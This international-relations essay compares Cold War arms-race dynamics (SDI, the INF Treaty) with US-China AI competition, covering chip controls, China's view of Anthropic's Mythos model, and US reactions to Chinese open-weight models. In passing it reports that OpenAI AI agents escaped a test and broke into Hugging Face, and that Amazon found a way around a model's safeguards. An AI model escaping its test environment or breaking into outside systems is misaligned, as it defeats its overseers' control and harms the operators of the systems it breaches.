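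Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and one on space weapons. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and the industry was using SDI to win more reliable funding for them, so this was a less clear case of a rival matching a build-up than it appeared. Most of the projects never got beyond paper research.

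Soviet leaders soon lost interest in copying SDI. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had judged that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree at their Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat a space-based defence. Engineers proposed missiles that would finish burning sooner, spin to spread the heat from a laser, or release decoys. One plan gave the heavy SS-18 eight second stages, so that a defender would face several targets early in the flight. Other projects would attack the American satellites.

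These countermeasures mostly used proven technology and cost relatively little, conditions under which Jervis thought arms races would die down. The government approved them in 1987 as a contingency plan in case arms talks failed or the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It carried out none of the planned missile modifications. Podvig argues that having the plan ready gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts.

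Soviet officials also began to hold back. A spacecraft called Skif-DM was due to release targets in orbit and track them with radar and a low-power laser, as a step towards an anti-satellite weapon. In February 1987 officials cancelled these experiments, probably because they could harm the Soviet position in the talks. The craft flew in May with most of its experiments removed and failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September work on its successor had stopped.

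This restraint was far from complete. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to anti-satellite tests in August 1983, but it continued to develop ground-based anti-satellite weapons and put an improved one into service in 1991. The United States tested its own system twice in 1984. Within two weeks of the second test, the Soviet Union ordered a similar weapon in response, but never flight-tested it. The United States used its system to destroy a satellite in September 1985, after which Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet halt lasted.

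#### Gorbachev separates the missile treaty

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but made all of them depend on limits to SDI. Reagan refused, and his subsequent directive, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (State Department), described the package as aimed at killing SDI. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to offer a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggesting that they take the SS-20, the main Soviet missile of this type, out of the package, and admitting that this would be a step backwards.

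By then Soviet leaders were less afraid of SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, attribute this partly to Soviet scientists who doubted that it would work and partly to the trust built at two summits. But Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him with an argument about American politics. He pointed out that Gorbachev needed a separate agreement on shorter-range weapons as soon as possible if he wanted a treaty on long-range ones while Reagan was still in office.

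American pressure also mattered, though perhaps less through SDI than many of Reagan's admirers think. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the arms race was overloading the economy and that a second one would finish the Soviet Union, according to a record quoted in National Review. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to the economic burden. He argues that SDI obstructed arms control and strengthened Soviet hardliners. Both accounts can be true if Gorbachev was worried mainly about the cost of the existing arms race and the prospect of a new one. The American missiles in Europe probably did more than SDI to produce the treaty, because Moscow badly wanted them removed.

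#### Was the restraint exploited or returned?

The first American response came on 3 March, when Reagan welcomed the offer and congratulated America's allies on their firmness (Reagan Library, 1987). The next day, American negotiators presented a draft treaty that a newspaper report in Papers Past called strikingly similar to the Soviet offer. But by crediting firmness for the offer, Reagan drew the lesson that Van Evera warns about in his model.

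In April the American secretary of state, George Shultz, also pressed Gorbachev to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile tested to a range of only 400 kilometres, although the treaty was to cover ranges starting at 500. Gorbachev agreed without consulting his chief of the general staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, who normally attended such discussions but arrived after Gorbachev had made the concession. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of these missiles. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". In October Gorbachev complained that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him.

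The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) lists several Soviet offers that the United States did not accept, including a 25 per cent cut in conventional forces in Europe. In December Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, but the American negotiator Paul Nitze said the United States could not agree. Reagan had told his officials that the summit must not complicate SDI, and he gave up no part of the program.

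Yet the United States signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that month, and both sides carried it out. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These totals exaggerate how one-sided the bargain was, because the American missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles mainly threatened America's allies. Soviet generals supported the treaty for this reason, although many objected to the Oka concession.

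The United States exploited Gorbachev's restraint during the bargaining but reciprocated it in the final treaty. His restraint does not seem to have made American leaders more hostile. In Red Square in May 1988, Reagan took back his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. Some Soviet officers saw the period differently. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, called his memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then collapsed within four years of the treaty, but its economic and political troubles explain this better than the loss of its intermediate-range missiles.

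### What made restraint believable

In the SDI case each side had a different decision to make, so the table gives it two columns.

| | Soviet Union, hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union, biological weapons | Soviet Union, facing SDI | United States, facing Soviet concessions in 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did it want? | At least to be safe from American nuclear threats. Its wider aims are disputed. | Unclear. It already had a long-standing programme. | To keep its ability to retaliate and, under Gorbachev, to end the arms race. | To remove Soviet missiles aimed at its allies and to keep SDI. |
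| Did build-up raise its fear and effort? | Yes, but work had already begun. | False reports of American weapons seem to have raised anthrax production. | Yes at first. By 1987 the fear had faded. | Soviet missiles had helped to bring American ones to Europe. |
| Did restraint calm it or invite more? | Nobody tried it. Sakharov expected neither trust nor restraint in return. | The programme grew, but Soviet leaders may not have believed in the restraint. | The United States offered none on SDI. | Both. It asked for more and then accepted large cuts of its own. |
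| Do the records show fear or a sense of opportunity? | Mostly a concern to keep up. | The decisive records are closed. | Fear among leaders, and opportunity for the defence industry. | Some officials expected a trick, while Reagan saw a chance for a deal. |

None of these cases shows a rival that saw restraint, believed in it and became more aggressive because of it. The American bargaining of 1987 comes closest, and it ended in a treaty. The sample is small, and it includes no clearly expansionist state that received a serious and visible offer; Stalin's Soviet Union might have been expansionist, but it received no such offer.

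Having a fallback makes restraint safer for a state, but can also make that restraint unconvincing to a rival. Oppenheimer's committee had the atomic stockpile to fall back on, Nixon had nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev had cheap countermeasures, so each could risk being cheated. But a concession that gives up little, like the one armoured ship that Britain dropped in 1906, reassures a rival much less than a large sacrifice does.

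In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all countries abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century. His generals had drafted the plan believing that Washington would almost certainly refuse, and that if it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Reagan took the proposal seriously, but some of his officials wanted to call it a publicity stunt. Savranskaya and Blanton describe the INF Treaty, by contrast, as a hugely unequal agreement that the Soviet leadership still considered in the national interest. A government looking for unilateral advantage would probably not have offered such terms.

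Even this did not persuade everyone. Two weeks before the December 1987 summit, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, wrote that Gorbachev's reforms were a breathing space before a further increase in Soviet power. Gates expected him to accept only cuts that protected existing Soviet advantages, although Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy far more missiles than the United States would. Analysts at the State Department read Gorbachev more accurately. The two agencies had much the same evidence, so prior beliefs about Soviet aims probably explain much of the difference.

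The character of the other side's leader clearly mattered. It is hard to imagine Stalin letting foreign inspectors into missile bases. Gorbachev did let them in, but in the same years he also presided over a secret biological weapons programme and its cover-up. The INF Treaty gave inspectors the right to visit Soviet sites and count what they found, which the Biological Weapons Convention did not.

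## How China has read American AI advances and chip controls

Historians used Kataev's papers and the Politburo's minutes to learn how Soviet leaders saw SDI. Nobody outside China's leadership has comparable records on AI, so the evidence comes from official statements, press reports citing anonymous officials, the opinions of Chinese analysts, and Beijing's actions. Officials write their statements partly for Washington, and those who talk to reporters anonymously may do so for the same audience, so Beijing's actions are more informative.

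### What the October 2022 rules did

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the equipment that makes them. Following an analysis by Gregory Allen, CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three American aims: to deny China high-end chips for AI and supercomputers, to stop it from designing and making its own, and to stop it from developing its own chipmaking machines. The last two aims were meant to keep China from catching up, which a ban on chip sales alone would have left it free to do.

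American officials described the chip controls as narrow. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a high fence around a small yard, but he also said export controls could wear down an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article that compares the controls with the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, quotes both remarks and notes that the controls kept expanding. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and the second Trump administration blacklisted eighty more Chinese firms in its first few months. The article finds that the Cold War embargo expanded in the same way, because civilian and military technology overlapped, Washington found other uses for the controls, and politicians competed to look tough. Beijing could easily take the expansion of the chip controls as proof that Washington had never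 sincerely meant to keep them narrow.

China's Foreign Ministry responded the day after the rules came out, accusing the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. A frightened government and an ambitious one would both have objected, so these statements are weak evidence of China's motive. When the United States tightened the controls in December 2024, China retaliated within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons.

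### Did the controls drive China to self-reliance?

CSIS argues that the controls pushed China into an all-out, state-backed effort to carry out every stage of semiconductor production itself. If so, the American controls made China compete harder, as the spiral model predicts.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that China's push to build its own chip industry predates them. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) cites the national chip fund that China set up in 2014, the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* (2015), and the five-year plans for 2016–20 and 2021–25. CSIS partly concedes this, describing China as "doubling down" on efforts that the country was already subsidising heavily.

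The last of these plans is weaker evidence for FDD's case than the 2014 fund and the 2015 plan. It predates the October 2022 rules, but the United States had already cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American products in 2018 and begun to restrict its larger rival Huawei in 2019. Beijing wrote the plan after those measures, so it is not evidence of what Beijing would have done without them.

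The three rounds of the chip fund give a rough measure of how the effort changed:

| Year | Capital of the national chip fund | American chip controls at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | About 139 billion yuan | None of the current ones |
| 2019 | About 204 billion yuan | Restrictions on particular firms, chiefly Huawei |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Controls on the whole country, already tightened once |

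The capital grew by 47 per cent from the first round to the second and by 69 per cent from the second to the third. China was therefore spending heavily before the controls and increased its spending faster after them. The comparison is approximate because it leaves out inflation, local subsidies and companies' own money, and because more advanced factories cost more to build regardless of US policy.

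In Richardson's equations, the early plans count toward *h*, which represents reasons to arm that do not depend on the other side. The later acceleration counts toward *l*, which represents the reaction to the other side. FDD shows that *h* was large, but *l* could still have been above zero.

According to CSIS, Beijing used to concentrate its funding on chip manufacturing because it assumed China could keep buying Western technology, but it now puts large sums into semiconductor research to replace that technology. The controls explain this change much better than a plan from 2014 does.

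Chinese companies changed their behaviour too. Huawei's personal computers had long used American parts from Qualcomm and Intel. After the 2019 restrictions, the company set out to replace its American suppliers, and CSIS counts 33 Chinese components in its Pura 70 phones and 5 from elsewhere. But Huawei reportedly relied on foreign manufacturing for its AI processors, using shell companies to trick the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC into making 2 million chiplets for them.

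FDD has better evidence for its claim that the controls hurt China. It reports that Chinese founders say export controls hold them back more than any lack of money or engineers, and that China cannot mass-produce chips equivalent to the leading American ones. A build-up can make a rival try harder and still achieve less, as Britain's naval build-up did to Germany before 1914.

The age of the policy does not settle whether China acted from fear or ambition, and both motives may have been present from the start. The 2015 plan called for breakthroughs in chips that matter for national information security, which suggests that officials disliked depending on foreign suppliers well before Washington gave them a concrete reason. FDD stresses that China wants advanced AI for its armed forces.

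Greater effort alone does not show a spiral, because the model also predicts growing hostility. Finding a substitute for a supplier that may cut off sales is a mild response compared with ordering eight battleships. China's ban on exporting metals is better evidence that the controls made Beijing more hostile.

### What Beijing did when Washington relaxed the controls

The United States began easing some of its restrictions in 2025, which offers a rare test of what the deterrence model says about restraint. The first step, in May, is a poor test. The Commerce Department withdrew the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration plan to limit chip sales to most of the world, but China gained little directly because it stayed under the older controls. On the same day, the department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law, and China's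 Commerce Ministry protested the warning.

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, built the H20, a weaker processor, for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked it in April 2025, then authorised licensed sales that August. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, connected the change to talks about rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had begun to restrict.

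China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to answer questions about alleged security flaws in the H20 chip. FDD reports that official guidance and state media then warned Chinese companies against relying on American chips.

China's pressure over rare-earth magnets makes this episode resemble Van Evera's version of the deterrence model. Beijing had good reason to think that this pressure had won the H20 licences, and in October 2025 it greatly widened its rare-earth controls. But ten days earlier, Washington had extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, so either the American concession or the new restriction could have prompted the Chinese escalation. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments made reciprocal concessions, each suspending its recent measure for a year.

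Trump then said, after meeting Xi, that he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US government began to consider applications individually, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

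Reports differ on how many chips reached China. In mid-September, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not shipping. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, later said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Both statements could be accurate, since the quarter ran for five weeks after Stan's article and the Hopper family includes chips other than the H200.

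In November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. Washington had issued new export rules the day before. Beijing may also have contributed. *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, reported that Beijing had been accepting fewer and fewer deliveries. This is weaker evidence than the official warnings about the H20, but it supports the same conclusion.

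FDD had predicted that Beijing would "pocket" any relaxation and that Chinese firms would stockpile American parts and copy them where they could. Chinese firms did want the chips, as sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter show. But a government intent on exploiting the opening would have told them to buy as many as possible before Washington changed its mind, and Beijing instead discouraged them from buying. On the whole, it neither exploited the relaxation nor offered comparable restraint on AI in return.

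Beijing seems to have treated the relaxation as temporary, and the halt in November 2026 would have confirmed its suspicion. It could also see the offer as a trap, because some American supporters of the sales argued openly that keeping China dependent on American technology would give Washington leverage. That argument gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chips whether it wants security or expansion. Beijing may also want to keep Huawei from losing customers to a better competitor.

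By Kydd's standard, licensing the chips was too small a concession to reassure Beijing, because the United States collected a quarter of the price on each sale and could stop the sales at any time. Beijing could therefore learn little about American intentions from it, and China's cool response is weak evidence of how it would respond to a larger concession.

### First reactions to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, so it gave a limited version to a group of companies, nearly all American, through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

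In *Claude Mythos*, the newsletter ChinaTalk translated some of the first Chinese reactions to Anthropic's model Mythos and described the mood as slightly grudging respect. Few commentators doubted Anthropic's account of the model, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the chip controls and some Chinese users call its models "anti-China AI". A writer for the technology site GeekPark defended the decision to hold Mythos back. Founder Park, a sister publication for entrepreneurs, was more cynical and compared the business model to a protection racket. It also argued that once the leading AI companies stopped selling their best models, weaker companies would struggle to catch up because they could no longer study those models.

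An anonymous Chinese security researcher interviewed by the technology outlet X.PIN was also alarmed, but thought the main danger was that people with little skill could now attempt serious attacks. The researcher saw the threat as coming from criminals everywhere, and hardly at all from the American government, and considered it sensible to let big companies test their defences first.

Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC saw a national problem. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software as their foreign counterparts, and Mythos had already found serious flaws in it. Glasswing's members could learn of these flaws early and fix them, while Chinese firms would have to find and fix them alone. IDC expected Chinese systems to stay exposed for longer and the gap in security technology to widen.

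Glasswing was about as defensive as a programme of this kind can be, yet these analysts thought it left China less safe. Their reaction is a clear example of the security dilemma. They may have overstated the danger, since Chinese users also benefit from published fixes to shared software, and technology consultants have a commercial reason to stress new risks.

A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. IDC's analysis suggests an innocent purpose, because access would have helped Chinese firms repair their systems, but it would also have helped China find flaws in American ones. The request shows that someone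 in China, probably with official backing, thought the model was important, but their reason is unclear.

### The June order and the August reports

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous uses. Three days later Amazon told the White House it had found a way around the safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that the government then barred all foreign nationals from both models, and that Anthropic could not easily comply, so it withdrew both completely. The order applied to foreigners “whether inside or outside the United States”, according to The Business Times's *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026).

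The White House order limiting Anthropic's exports may have been aimed partly at China. A source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Fortune (2026) noted that the evidence for this was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had never raised the subject with the company. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026).

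The order took little away from China, since Anthropic already prohibited use of its products there. But it showed Beijing that the American government could decide overnight who might use a private company's model. Chinese officials who had wondered whether Mythos was a commercial product or a national asset now had more reason to see it as a national asset. The order and its partial reversal look more like improvisation than a plan, but governments tend to miss improvisation in a rival's actions.

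By late June, Chinese security firms and leading state universities were training specialists and building networks of AI agents to counter AI-driven attacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). The article, from a small trade site, describes the work as both defensive and offensive. Some of the projects would probably have gone ahead without Mythos.

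In August Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese officials feared someone could use Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which summarises the report, adds that they resented being refused access even for ordinary use. They were reportedly drafting countermeasures, including sanctions and additions to China's list of restricted entities, in case Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, which also summarises the report, says Beijing had no immediate plan to act.

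These officials were speaking a few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and a leaked threat can serve as a warning. It would also have been a weak threat, because Anthropic does not operate in China. But Beijing had shown in June that it would retaliate in a dispute like this. After the Pentagon added the Chinese companies Alibaba and BYD to a blacklist of firms with military links, Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth companies. Its plans for AI followed the same pattern of matching an American move and avoiding the first one.

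### What officials said in public

In public, official sources mostly accused Americans of exaggerating. In a May commentary, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) responded to a paper in which Anthropic called for tighter chip controls and a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The newspaper complained that a technology company was posing as an expert on international affairs.

At the end of August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set terms for AI talks with the United States. It called for a clear distinction between real security threats and "mere technological competition", and said the United States must first prove that its AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking.

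In September, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of presenting economic competition as a threat after the CIA's deputy director called Chinese AI firms legitimate targets for espionage, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The same month, a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" after Amodei published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China, as Castillo and Chan reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The essay was unlikely to reassure Beijing, because it proposed that the two countries slow down together while the United States kept its lead.

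Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, was much more worried about the technology. In an article for the journal of China's internet regulator, he cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that endangered critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen also criticised foreign export controls but did not mention China's own offensive operations.

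This article is the best public evidence that the fear Bloomberg described was real. Chen was writing for officials who have to protect Chinese networks, and an exaggerated account of American power would have made his own government look vulnerable. But a security minister also gains money and authority when others feel threatened, much as Soviet design bureaus benefited from SDI.

Chen's list of dangers began with hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and undermine the Communist Party's hold on power, rather than with cyberattacks. A government with this fear could want only security and still be very hard to reassure. Even if Washington promised never to attack Chinese power stations, it could not stop people from using American models to criticise the Party.

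China and the United States often make the same complaints about each other. Chinese officials describe their own AI as open and commercial, and American AI as a danger. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found the same asymmetry in both publics, so these descriptions don't require unusual suspicion or bad faith in Beijing, though they are consistent with either.

At least one Chinese engineer describes the race in terms close to the spiral model. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog in September that slowing his own work would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. He concluded that he had "no choice" but to join the arms race, and added that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). The post spread widely, but its popularity is weak evidence of what the leadership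 believes.

### What the talks of 2026 reveal

China kept talking to the United States about AI throughout these disputes. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to begin a dialogue between their governments, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by scholars at Tsinghua University. Stan points out that they signed nothing. In Washington on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted new limits, The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

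China's interest in AI talks with the United States predates Mythos. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, recalls that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. Fear of Mythos therefore did not create the policy, though Mythos may have made the subject more urgent.

The September agreement also suggests that Beijing's August conditions were a bargaining position. Beijing had demanded that the United States first prove its companies faced equal rules, yet Xi accepted a safety channel while Trump was still resisting limits. Beijing could answer that a channel for exchanging warnings falls short of the "substantive" talks it meant.

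In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

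The most revealing thing about the Shenzhen summit may be that it went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi neither cancelled the meeting nor refused to discuss AI, as a leader who regarded each new control as an intolerable threat might have done. But the summit also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, so China may have tolerated the chip rules for the sake of trade.

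None of these agreements required China or the United States to give up anything it was known to want. Commanders already have good reason to keep control of their own weapons, so an expansionist state could accept the principle as readily as a security-seeking one. The agreements therefore give Chinese officials no more reason to feel reassured about the United States than they give American officials to feel reassured about China.

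### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the leadership knows how Beijing has assessed Mythos. Beijing might see it as exposing a temporary weakness in Chinese networks, as preparation for an American attack, or as a capability China should copy as soon as possible. Chen's article is consistent with all three views. His ministry presumably knows whether Chinese hackers gained access to Mythos, as American officials suspected. If they did, the fear in August may have come from seeing what it could do.

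The Chinese government also publishes a total for defence spending but no figure for military AI, and a university or private company may develop a system that the army later adopts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether spending on military AI jumped after April 2026 or kept growing as before. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on the infrastructure of neighbouring countries. If the documents are genuine, China is preparing to attack as well as to defend itself, but many governments that fear attack do the same.

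China's calls for cooperation are the hardest to interpret, because they may be meant either to reassure or to gain time. Xiao Qian, another of the Tsinghua scholars, warns that governments may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and argues that both countries would gain from better communication. This is true even if neither trusts the other. But a state that is behind also gains from any rule that slows the leader, and several Chinese proposals have this effect. China already makes public AI services pass a security review before launch, so it would give up very little by demanding that American firms accept similar rules.

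China's support for open models is also ambiguous. Releasing a model's weights lets rivals inspect and use it, which looks like good faith, but it also spreads Chinese technology abroad and weakens American companies that charge for access. An offer to let foreign inspectors check how China trains and uses its most capable models would be harder to explain as a tactic, because the inspections would expose commercial and military secrets.

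## How the United States has read Chinese AI advances

American officials have discussed Chinese AI far more openly than Chinese officials have discussed Mythos. Congress publishes its bills, testimony and reports, and presidents give speeches. This public record does not prove what anyone privately believes, since many foreign policy professionals in Washington describe pressure to sound tough on China. But it helps show whether Americans became suspicious of China because of its AI advances or were suspicious already.

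### DeepSeek R1 and the talk of Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. It was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on training. That figure covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, but investors began to doubt that AI companies needed so many expensive chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes this as the largest one-day loss in American stock market history.

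The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". He meant it partly as praise, since he had described the open release as a gift to the world two days earlier. Senator Chuck Schumer used the same comparison as a warning. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but he also said cheaper AI could be a good thing.

The launch of Sputnik, to which R1 has been compared, was itself a display of military power because the Soviet government used a missile that could carry a warhead. R1, by contrast, came from a company, and Americans could download and study it. It showed them that their lead was shorter than they had thought, but gave them very little evidence of what the Chinese government wanted.

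Congress treated DeepSeek's R1 as a security threat. Within two weeks of its release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end trade and joint research in AI with China, and the leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. In February, two House members proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. In April, the committee accused DeepSeek of spying, stealing from American companies and evading export controls. The administration blocked H20 exports to China the same month.

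The White House put more weight on speed. Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In May the Commerce Department withdrew the AI diffusion rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

Most of the suspicion was older than R1. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, the day after R1 came out and six days before the stock market reacted, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to R1.

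Under Kydd's model, this reaction is more reasonable than it looks. R1 gave Americans little reason to trust Beijing less, but it shrank their lead, which made misplaced trust look more dangerous.

### The open-weight models of 2026

The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that it matched American models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. People in the field mostly disagreed about how fast China was catching up. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, replied that China still lacked the best chips and enough data.

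Officials and lawmakers told Axios they feared that Beijing would use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. They could have suspected this without GLM-5.2, and the model's release was not evidence of it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said China might well have better models that it had kept private. He may be right, but this is hard to test, because outsiders can't tell a Chinese company that has published all its models from one that has held some back.

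GLM-5.2 appeared while the administration was still deciding how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One security researcher worried that restricting American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models might soon do. Fear of China thus became an argument against domestic restrictions, separate from any measure aimed at China.

A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, revived earlier efforts within the administration to ban advanced Chinese AI, according to an Axios story relayed in Sputnik's *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news outlet with its own reasons to stress American anxiety. Lawmakers also said that Chinese companies had built their models with stolen American technology, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech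 To Build AI Models* (2026). AP (2026) reported that cheap, open Chinese models were gaining ground in the United States.

A breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was awkward for supporters of a ban on open-weight models. That summer, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the site. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, helped to contain the breach while Washington was considering such a ban.

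The accusation of theft mainly concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted a monopoly, as Castillo and Chan reported.

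In November a joint congressional report went further, calling the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the world dependent on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its foreword compares the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove.

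This comes closer to inferring intent from conduct than the earlier reactions did, because it rests on how Chinese companies distribute their models and who pays for them. But the House Homeland Security Committee also found that Americans choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that no American open-weight model can compete on those terms. A company that only wanted customers would behave much the same way. Both explanations could be true, since the Chinese government could still be supporting such companies for strategic reasons. The first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would reduce dependence on China without giving Beijing much new to fear.

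### The case for denying China the means

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, argue that China wants to overturn the present world order and is planning to invade Taiwan, and would therefore sign an AI treaty only to gain an advantage. They say courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. In their view, even a slowdown that both countries honored would suit China, because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them.

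They also think inspectors could not detect cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and there is nothing to count that would reveal the change. They note that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, sometimes ended up helping countries' weapons programmes. They expect the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, to spread American technology in the same way while slowing the United States down.

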